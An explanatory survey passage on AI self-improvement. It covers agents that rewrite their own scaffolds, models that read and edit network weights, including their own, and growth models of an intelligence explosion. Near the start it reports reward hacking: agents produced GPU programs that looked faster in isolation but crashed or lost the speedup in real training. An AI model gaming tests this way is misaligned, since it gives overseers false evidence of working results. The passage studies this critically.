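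In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The seven kept rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were coming faster over time. In two further runs, the outer agent kept two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

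| Held-out test | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile as a fraction) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

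The final agent beat the starting agent on every test, so luck in the selection does not fully explain the gains. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because no selection task resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from one task that each agent tried three times.

Reward hacking fell as well. The researchers asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then used the programs in training real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speedup in training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32% for the final one (about 12), compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The measure doesn't show whether an agent deliberately exploited the test, since honest but fragile work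 can fail in the same way. The researchers also couldn't tell which rewrites caused the drop. One plausible cause is a sentence the outer agent added to the prompts, reminding the model that its score would depend on hidden data.

### Was the improved agent better at improving?

Srikanth and colleagues tested directly whether improvements compound, in what they call the ignition test. They used the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent as the outer agent in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent, so they differed only in the outer agent.

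The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 with the discovered agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion. The result at least suggests that an agent discovered in days could edit about as well as one that took people two years to build. It is unclear whether the rewrites had made the agent a better editor, because the starting agent was never tested as the editor.

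The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more positive evidence. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. When the starting agent made every edit, that figure fell to 32.5% and progress tapered off sooner. The improved agents were therefore probably better at making working successors, though this advantage is far from compounding.

A newer system made most of its progress at the start. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) followed one agent through ten rounds of changes to its own code. The first successful update raised its score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. Two of the updates made it worse. Gains get harder as a score approaches 100%, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agent had become worse at improving itself, but its progress certainly didn't accelerate. The survey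 *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

### Diagnosis against search and selection

Ren and colleagues' system, ELITE, is also the best available test of how much an agent can improve itself through diagnosis alone. In each round, the agent reads its own code and a short history of past changes, then writes seven proposals, each naming a specific limitation and a fix. It builds seven separate versions of itself, reads the results and combines the changes that fit together. Automatic checks reject any version that doesn't run properly, but the agent never learns how well a version solves programming problems.

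The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| System | Problems tried during development | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
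| ELITE | 0 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE achieved nearly the same gain on SWE-bench Pro without using any test scores, and it finished in about five hours, compared with 43 and 16 for the other two systems. The comparison favours those two systems because they had chosen their agents on the same 60 Pro problems that the researchers used for the final scores, so only ELITE's Pro result is a held-out test. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used, the other two barely improved. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE gained 12.3 points on Pro and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.7, but ELITE again did better on the other tests.

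This is good evidence that a model can improve a scaffold by reading it. But the method still needs some selection, which the automatic checks provide. Without them, the average Pro score fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. The starting agent also seems to have been easy to improve. In the first successful round, six of the seven separate versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so nearly any sensible change would have helped. The seventh scored 3.3%. When Ren and colleagues began with a better scaffold and the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5, the Pro score rose less, from 71.7% to 83.3%.

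Selecting versions by score can still help. In a single run, the researchers tested ELITE's seven versions on 30 Pro problems each round and kept the best one instead of combining them. The Pro score reached 91.7%, but the scores on the other two tests were lower than ELITE's. Testing on Pro problems had helped the system find changes that suited those problems specifically.

AIDE² relied much more heavily on selection. Its outer agent proposed many sensible textbook ideas, such as keeping several separate populations of solutions, but most of them failed. More than nine in ten of its changes failed overall, so it couldn't predict their effects well. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score but not on the private one. Some of its successes came from a correct diagnosis, however. The starting agent had put its entire history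 into many of its prompts, and the final agent used short summaries instead, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter. The outer agent also found that a single failed case crashed the whole scoring script for one task, and repaired the script.

It is unknown how much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement depends on its agents knowing their own weaknesses. The agents read their logs before every change, and the published comparisons keep this step. A random baseline like the one Ling and colleagues used on weights would be too easy to beat, because random edits to a program usually break it. A better control would give the editor another agent's logs, to test whether general knowledge of how to build coding agents is enough.

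An outside agent can clearly do this work. AIDE²'s outer agent improved a different agent that ran on another company's model, and the unchanging editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine test improved agents that had long since diverged from it. The 11 extra points from self-editing probably reflect better tools, which would help an agent edit any agent's code. None of this requires privileged access to one's own workings, and whatever makes the model handle a problem badly remains hidden in its weights.

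Even the scaffold can become hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues describe their final agent as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which of its components matter. One component lowers a solution's score when that score is far from the typical score of the top solutions, to avoid choosing a solution that was merely lucky. When the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that this rule had never changed the agent's choice and had remained in the code only because it was part of a rewrite that scored well.

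## Language models that edit weights, including their own

In November 2026, researchers began letting language models change weights directly, by writing out new numbers or a short program that computes them. This differs from rewriting an agent's scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged, and from systems such as SEAL, which change weights only through ordinary training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) named the approach weight-space programming. In that work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited much smaller networks. Other groups soon had models edit their own weights, which is the most direct test so far of whether a mind with access to its own mechanisms can improve them.

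### Reading and repairing small networks

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the raw weights of four networks that play simple computer games. Each has about 17,000 weights. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the networks, but it named the right game every time. It also named the shapes that three small image-generating networks draw.

These are only seven answers, and the prompt helped Astra a lot with the games by labelling the inputs for the player's piece, the moving objects and so on. In one network, the important weights for the player's piece lay along the bottom row of the grid, so the piece was probably a paddle and the game Breakout. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned the same weights into heat maps with a few lines of code, and thinks a person could recognise at least three of the games from them. Willison (2026) reports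 in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that an open model running on a laptop can also read weights like this.

Unaided reading gets worse as networks grow. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. Astra may have managed 17,000 labelled weights because finding the player's piece doesn't require reading most of the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the unaided reading in its experiments as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning that the model did sums on nearby weights and relied on general knowledge for the rest, instead of following a signal through the network.

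Astra did better with tools. Using Python, it correctly identified every copying head (an attention head that helps a model repeat earlier text) in three small language models. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) rates this as the strongest part of its experiment because researchers could check the answers against measurements. The paper also notes that Astra used a method human researchers had already published.

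In one experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them. Astra could read every weight in both models and analyse them in Python, but it failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right about all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

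The repair of the simulated car is clearer. The car had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and it had failed in all 256 trials. After reading the weights and a record of one failure, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one attempt. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its Breakout network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps. Their trained networks did better in two other games, narrowly in one and by a wide margin in the other. Maier explains that Astra came up with a simple program, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also concludes that leading models can compile programs into weights. A model that writes a network this way chooses what each part does,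 but it may still be unable to explain a trained network.

### The edit that stopped the loops

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with about 800 million weights. In "thinking" mode, the model writes out its reasoning before answering and often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

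Astra proceeded in four steps:

1. It read some of the model's answers and confirmed that looping was a serious problem.
2. It wrote four pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and compared the model's activations on them. The difference gave it a direction, $v$, in which the activations shift when the model loops.
3. It changed weights in two layers so that they would push the activations the opposite way.
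4. It tested different choices of weights and strengths on practice problems.

A direction here is a pattern of changes to a list of 1,024 numbers. Each layer adds its own contribution to this list as the list passes through the network. If unit $j$ has activity $a_j$ and output weights $w_j$, it contributes $a_j w_j$. Astra picked 64 units in each of the two layers and replaced $w_j$ with $w_j - c_j v$, where $c_j$ sets how much of the direction to subtract. The chosen units in a layer then add

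$$\sum_j a_j w_j \;-\; \Big(\sum_j c_j a_j\Big)\, v.$$

The first sum is the units' old contribution, and the second changes the activations along $v$ by an amount that depends on how active the units are. The edit changes $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* lets visitors watch the original and edited models answer the same question.

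The limit in these tests was 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the results:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers that hit the token limit (MATH-500) | 93.0% | 33.1% |

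An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues published, and repeated the evaluation. The edit therefore works, but Astra may not find an edit as good every time. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each limit on testing. With 25 test runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%. Hu and colleagues later found large differences between editing runs (*Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, 2026).

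Critics objected to how Takehi and colleagues presented the result. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) points out that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of up to about 172,000 weights. For the language model, it used code and repeated tests, as a human engineer would. Goedecke thinks a competent researcher would have taken the same steps.

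Astra also had a hint. Its prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not say how to fix it, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. Qwen's documentation also warns about the loops. Astra still had to confirm the fault, find where to act and design the edit. This is good evidence that a strong model can turn a partial diagnosis into a working repair, but weaker evidence that it can find an unknown fault.

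### Other cures for the same fault

The simplest fix is to turn thinking mode off, which is the model's default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% on MATH-500 with thinking mode off and the same token limit. A user could recover about as much of the score by changing one setting as Astra did by editing weights.

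Other methods can find similar edits. Astra took about eight hours and 28 test runs to choose which weights to change and by how much. Barry did the same job with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints. This took two calculations of about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* also reports that Salloum and Ali used the published logs to design an optimisation method that beat Astra's repair with fewer test runs. Both projects benefited from seeing Astra's work.

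Wang and colleagues showed that the edit is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. They improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets how hard to push. They also found that building the direction from short invented texts, as Astra had done, worked much better than using the small model's real answers.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edit with a very small amount of ordinary training, which changed between 140 and 139,750 weights and took two to nine minutes on one graphics chip. With the full token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction and the best trained edits about 46%. With only 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the trained edit 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength trained edit raised the full-limit score to 62.2%.

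Syed's training mainly changed weights in the first three layers, far from the weights Astra had edited. Restricting the edit to one channel in each of these layers made it equivalent to adding three fixed lists of numbers to the model's activations. The loops can therefore be fixed in several quite different ways. An editor that finds one fix may understand what causes the loops, or it may have changed one of many places where an adjustment in roughly the right direction helps.

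Tests of weight editing need to distinguish reasoning about the weights from trial and error. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of editing tasks, warns that an agent with unlimited test runs could find a good edit by trial and error alone. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) counts 42 tasks in WeightBench, including some that ask an agent to recognise an impossible request. The impossible requests are useful because an agent that only searches can run out of tries without knowing whether a solution exists.

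### A small model edits itself

Ling and colleagues had the same looping model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, edit itself. Their system, Self-WSP, shows the model a list of 318 blocks of weights and some of its graded answers to practice questions. The model picks one or two blocks, sees summary statistics and a few of the values, and proposes an edit. A fixed program applies the edit to a copy and keeps it if the copy correctly answers enough additional practice questions. The edited model then makes the next proposal.

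In the best results, one model's GSM8K score rose from 11.8% to 62.2%, and another's MATH-500 score rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. Some successful edits were very small. One raised the MATH-500 score to 24.2% by changing only 16 numbers, which control how quickly information from earlier text fades in parts of the first layer.

These are the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues also picked some runs in advance and tested them regardless of their results. With the best version of the list, those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500, so even an ordinary run could help. The GSM8K gains fell into two groups, with 11 of 24 runs improving by more than 23 points in validation and the other 13 by less than 10.

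The model showed little sign of understanding what it was doing. In the most successful single proposal, it read two blocks in the first layer and found that the second averaged −1.979. It multiplied the first block by this number and added the number to the second. It wrote that somebody had wrongly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this, but undoing it would have required division. Even so, its correct answers rose from 12 to 78 on one batch of 128 practice questions and from 20 to 87 on another, and the resulting model scored 61.0% on the GSM8K test.

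Another explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question. Of the model's 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or made a change that the instructions had forbidden. The program kept 12% of the valid ones.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a random sampler. When the list of blocks was in random order, the best random run scored 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-editing run scored 31.9%. The model did better on MATH-500, where it reached 17.3%. Random search found no improvement there with the same number of tries, and reached 13.6% with about 70% more.

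This comparison does not cover the 62.2% result, which came from a run that later used a list in layer order. The model's preference for the first layer on that list helped because changes to the forgetting rate there happened to work well. A random sampler that also favored the first layer might have found the same changes, and testing one would show whether the model contributed anything beyond that preference.

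Even a single random edit sometimes helped. Ling and colleagues tried 352 of them for each kind of mathematics. On GSM8K, 78 clearly lowered the score, 24 raised it by more than the normal variation between runs, and the best scored 22.3%. A simpler edit that Astra had also published, which set part of one layer to zero, scored 22.0%. Astra's main edit scored 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500. Calculating the loop direction therefore gave Astra a better edit than random search found in this test.

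### A larger model edits itself

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, much better tools. The model could read its weights and activations, run Python code and test itself on practice problems, but the software blocked ordinary training. In each test, the original and edited versions answered the same problems with the same random seed, so that luck affected both similarly.

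At the start of a session, the software reported how the model was failing. In one session, 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop in time. It compared its activations during finished and unfinished answers, found the largest difference in a late layer, and tried to remove that difference. In its tests, this made the results worse.

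The model then moved to layer 8 and compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones. It used the difference, a direction $u$, to change the two matrices (tables of weights) that write the layer's output:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W.$$

This weakens the matrix's output along $u$ by 5%. The edit did better in all three tests, and the model submitted it. On the practice problems in its tests, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On new problems, with a limit four times as high, it rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

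This session shows more understanding than anything in Self-WSP. The model formed a hypothesis about its own failure, rejected several edits that didn't work and explained the one it chose. But the software had reported the symptom and supplied a function for weakening a direction. The model's first hypothesis about where to edit was also wrong, so it still depended on testing.

The larger gain came from a second set of sessions, in which the software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. One edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 4.0 percentage points, and another by 6.6, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fan and colleagues collected eight answers to every problem, so these gains are far too large to be luck in the testing.

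The best edit simply added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every layer of a certain type. This bias affects how quickly a layer forgets, much like the numbers that Self-WSP changed. After the edit, more of the model's answers finished before the limit. The edit based on a careful comparison of activations produced a much smaller gain, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how well the editor understood itself.

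All eight sessions began from the original weights, and no edit built on another. Fan and colleagues present the sessions as a steady improvement because each of the three submitted edits was better than the last, but if the edits were independent attempts, they would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also planted a fault in a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual variation in its weights. The copy could then solve nothing. They gave it to the undamaged model and told that model only that some values were corrupt.

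The model first targeted the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with that matrix's typical weight. One matrix in layer 30, which was the right one, had a ratio of 1,397, while no other matrix it checked had a ratio above about 162. The model limited the extreme values in this matrix and, as a precaution, in 19 others.

The repair raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had done harm. The model had correctly found the cause, but it couldn't predict which parts of its repair were safe to leave out.

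This is the clearest success in finding a fault by reading weights, but simple statistics can reveal noise this large. A bad habit of reasoning spread across many ordinary-looking weights would be harder to find. The editor was also an undamaged model that was asked to repair a damaged copy, so the experiment did not test whether a damaged model can repair itself.

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to smaller models in the same family. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model's edits broke it in testing, and it withdrew them. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that took its score from 47.5% to 0%. Neither of the latter two could repair its damaged copy. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger.

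The evidence for this trend is thin because most of it comes from one session per model and task. When the 27B model edited its own weights under the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit. It succeeded later with a shorter limit, which made tests quicker and let it run more of them. The smaller models didn't get the shorter limit. The repair task is a fairer comparison, and only the largest model succeeded at it.

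### Five generations of edits

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did let edits build on one another. Their system, SELFWRITE, uses a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new problems and studies its right and wrong answers. In each of eight separate sessions, it then writes a program that edits its weights. The system tests all eight edits on a fixed set of 500 selection problems, which the model never sees, and merges the best one if it improves the score. The edited model writes the next generation's edits.

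| Generation | Gain on the selection problems (points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

On 500 test problems not used in the process, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model answered each problem four times, so the 1.45-point gain is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The number of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 11.

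The gain on the selection problems was larger, at 2.50 points, as expected when a system picks the best of eight edits on the same problems each time. If all eight edits had no effect and chance moved each measured score with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still appear to gain about 0.7 points on average. Some of the later steps may therefore be luck. Luck can also make the next step look smaller, because the new edit is compared with a score that was already too high.

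The model had more information about its own behaviour than the one in Self-WSP, because it could read its full reasoning and measure its activations. But the prompt suggested a typical edit, finding the difference between activations on right and wrong answers and removing it. Later generations could also read the programs and results of earlier attempts. If they had become better at editing, these records might have been the cause instead of the changed weights.

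### What the self-editing added

| | Takehi and colleagues | Ling and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who edits whom | GPT-6 Astra edits Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-0.8B edits itself | Qwen3.5-27B edits itself | Qwen3.8-27B edits itself |
| Access | Weights through Python; up to 50 test runs | Statistics and a few weights; graded answers | Weights and activations through Python; 20 test runs | Weights, activations and full reasoning; records of earlier edits |
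| Best gain | MATH-500: 7.9% to 48.1% | GSM8K: 11.8% to 62.2%; MATH-500: 7.0% to 32.2% | 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems | 76.30% to 77.75% on 500 unseen problems |
| Controls | A second model that rarely loops | Random edits; an editor that never changes | Same problems and seeds; a planted fault | Hidden selection problems; separate test problems |
| Evidence of understanding | Found a direction behind a fault that the prompt had mentioned | Very little; explanations contradicted edits | Located the planted fault; tested and dropped wrong ideas | Used its own right and wrong answers, as the prompt suggested |
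| Evidence of compounding | Not tested | None on average; a few runs kept improving | None; every session started afresh | Four gains with no sign of acceleration |

None of these editors needed introspection, because an outside model could have used the same tools. In Ling and colleagues' study, the frozen editor did about as well on average as one that received its own edits, so a model this weak gained no clear advantage from editing itself.

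Skill seems to have mattered more than self-access. In the same evaluation, Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B beat the small model's best edit of itself by nearly five points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH-500. Astra also had better tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill, but self-access didn't make up for the small model's disadvantages. No comparable test exists for the 27B models.

The evidence for compounding is weak. Ling and colleagues continued their best MATH-500 models for 12 more rounds, and scores rose from 8–22% to 28–32%, but typical runs made little further progress. On GSM8K, the best continued run reached 62.2%, but a run that started from the original model with the better list had already reached 61.0%, so the extra rounds added very little.

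Zhang and Li's results are more encouraging in one respect, because a model that had edited itself three times could still write a useful fourth edit. If the edits were also making it a better editor, one would hope to see larger gains or less work per gain. But the gains were small and uneven, and each generation had the same allowance of eight sessions. Still, five generations are too few to rule out a slow improvement.

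### Repairs, new abilities and side effects

Astra's edit mostly let the small model finish answers it could already reach. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that their editing removed an obstacle but couldn't add an ability the model lacked. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) likewise attributes the first model's improvement to removing loops from a model with a "pathological baseline".

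The 27B model's gains in Fan and colleagues' study look similar. In several examples, the original model had worked out the right answer and then repeated one sentence until it ran out of tokens. Self-WSP edited the same looping model that Astra had repaired, under the same sampling settings, and much of its gain probably has the same source. An intelligence explosion would need more than repairs of this kind, because once a model finishes all its answers, they can't make it better at problems it gets wrong.

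Zhang and Li's result is harder to classify. Their model solved 11 more problems at least once in four tries. It may have learned to solve harder problems, finished more often within the token limit, or been lucky.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to a new ability. An editor receives 16 examples of a task, may run the target model up to 50 times, and has to change the model's weights so that it can do the task without seeing any examples. The finding in the title, that such edits match fine-tuning, suggests that weight editing can do more than remove loops. But models can already learn these tasks from examples in a prompt, so the edit makes an available skill permanent. The result doesn't show that an editor can give a model a kind of reasoning that neither has.

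Looking at the work as well as the final answer can show whether an edit changed the model's calculation or merely made it start submitting the answer it had already computed. *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* uses problems that the edited model solves by running code, so researchers can compare the code from before and after an edit.

Edits have often improved performance on other tasks too, mainly because the faults were general. Stopping the loops also helped Qwen3.5-0.8B follow instructions. The 27B model used only written mathematics problems to repair its damaged copy, yet the copy's average score on six image tests rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the undamaged model's score. That gain would be unlikely if the model had just fitted its repair to the mathematics problems.

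But edits that improved results on one test did not always improve them on another. Astra's edit scored 39.9% on IFEval when made with 25 test runs and 49.0% when made with only 10. In Self-WSP with the randomly ordered list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on questions outside the practice set. The program had accepted those edits because they happened to do well on a small number of questions.

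Poor tests can hide much worse damage. The 9B model in Fan and colleagues' study tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong. Its score on those problems could not fall, so the tests could not reveal that it was losing the ability to solve the others. It submitted an edit that left it unable to answer any of the 200 unseen problems.

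## How fast improvement would compound: growth models and the record of AI development

The language models that edited their own weights made small and uneven gains, over too few generations to show whether the gains would compound. Growth models calculate what would happen over many rounds, given an assumption about how much each improvement speeds up work on the next.

### Returns on reinvestment

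*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI spends thinking time on improving itself, which gives it more or better thinking to spend on the next improvement. The paper compares this with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a chain reaction goes on to produce an average of $k$ neutrons. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor $k$ was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. In a bomb $k$ might be about 2.3.

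People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can be seen as disagreeing about $k$. Some think that each further step of progress needs exponentially more computing, so that $w$ units of work return only about $\log w$. With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests a million units would gain 6. Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the return only to 6.000003, so the process would in effect stop. Others expect a $k$ slightly above 1, by analogy with the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding.

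Yudkowsky expects a much higher value, partly because human evolution didn't slow down sharply. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, although he admits that this comparison is very crude. He also considers the objection that most of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across generations and which a species can acquire only once. He replies that every advance is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that he sees no particular reason for such gains to end with us. He concedes that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

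The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

Here $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, $O$ rises with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, growth is only linear.

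Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. One is a possible overhang, meaning a stock of computers or written knowledge that a new AI could quickly use. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of his chapter on the forum LessWrong, objects that such stocks are one-off and have probably already been used up. If so, the case for a fast explosion depends on a huge increase in optimisation power. The equation doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify how $R$ changes as the system improves.

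### Deriving the pace from r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the automation of AI research, use a number, $r$, that researchers can at least try to measure. It is how many times the software level $S$ doubles when cumulative research input $C$ doubles. $S$ is how much useful work an AI developer gets from a fixed amount of computing, so it doubles when the same work needs half as many chips. $C$ is all the research effort so far. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years and the next 1,000 double its software level, $r$ is 1.

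Now suppose that AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. We can work out the pace in four steps:

1. By the definition of $r$, $S$ is proportional to $C^r$. To double $S$, $C$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling of $S$ therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per day.
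4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| $r$ | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 |
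| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 12, 11, 10, 8, 8 |

The dividing line is at $r = 1$, which in Bostrom's terms is the case where recalcitrance stays constant. Below it, growth slows down even though the software never stops improving. At $r = 1.2$ the doubling times shrink and their sum is finite:

$$1 + 0.89 + 0.89^2 + \dots \approx 9.2.$$

Under the formula, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about nine years. No real system can double forever, so the formula must fail before then, when the software reaches the limits of what the chips can do.

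An $r$ above 1 doesn't guarantee a sudden explosion. If $r$ is 1.2, the software has to double six times, becoming 64 times as good, before the pace of improvement doubles, and that takes more than four and a half years. The weeks or hours that Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 would need a much higher $r$ or a much faster start. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guesses that there is about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

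Nobody knows $r$ well, and a modest error in the estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion, since values of 0.7 and 1.2 lead to opposite outcomes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about $r$ rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds some evidence of increasing returns, but this is highly uncertain. One respondent on the forum doubts that more estimates would help and recommends directly studying the obstacles to automating research, such as AI systems' need for many examples and their difficulty in learning on the job.

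### What self-understanding would have to change

Suppose that a mind gains a full understanding of its own workings, and that this makes its research ten times as productive from then on. At $r = 0.7$, the next doubling takes a tenth of the time it would have taken. But the one after that still takes 1.35 times as long, and so on. Since

$$1.35^{n} = 10 \quad\text{gives}\quad n \approx 7.7,$$

the pace is back at its old level after about eight doublings.

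This would still be an important gain. If the next doubling would otherwise have taken a year, those eight doublings would take less than three years instead of 28, and the software would be 256 times as good. With $r$ above 1, the gain matters even more to anyone living through it, because it shortens the nine years in the example above to 11 months. But a one-time gain can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

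Improvement can keep accelerating only if self-understanding keeps improving along with the software. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling of the software would also have to bring insight that makes research another 35% more productive just to hold the pace steady. Eight doublings would need about a tenfold gain from insight, and the next eight would need another. A supporter of the introspective claim could argue that this is plausible because a smarter mind understands itself better, while a critic could answer that a more complex mind is also harder to understand. The self-editing experiments can't settle this disagreement, because no experiment has measured how a model's understanding of itself changes over many rounds of improvement.

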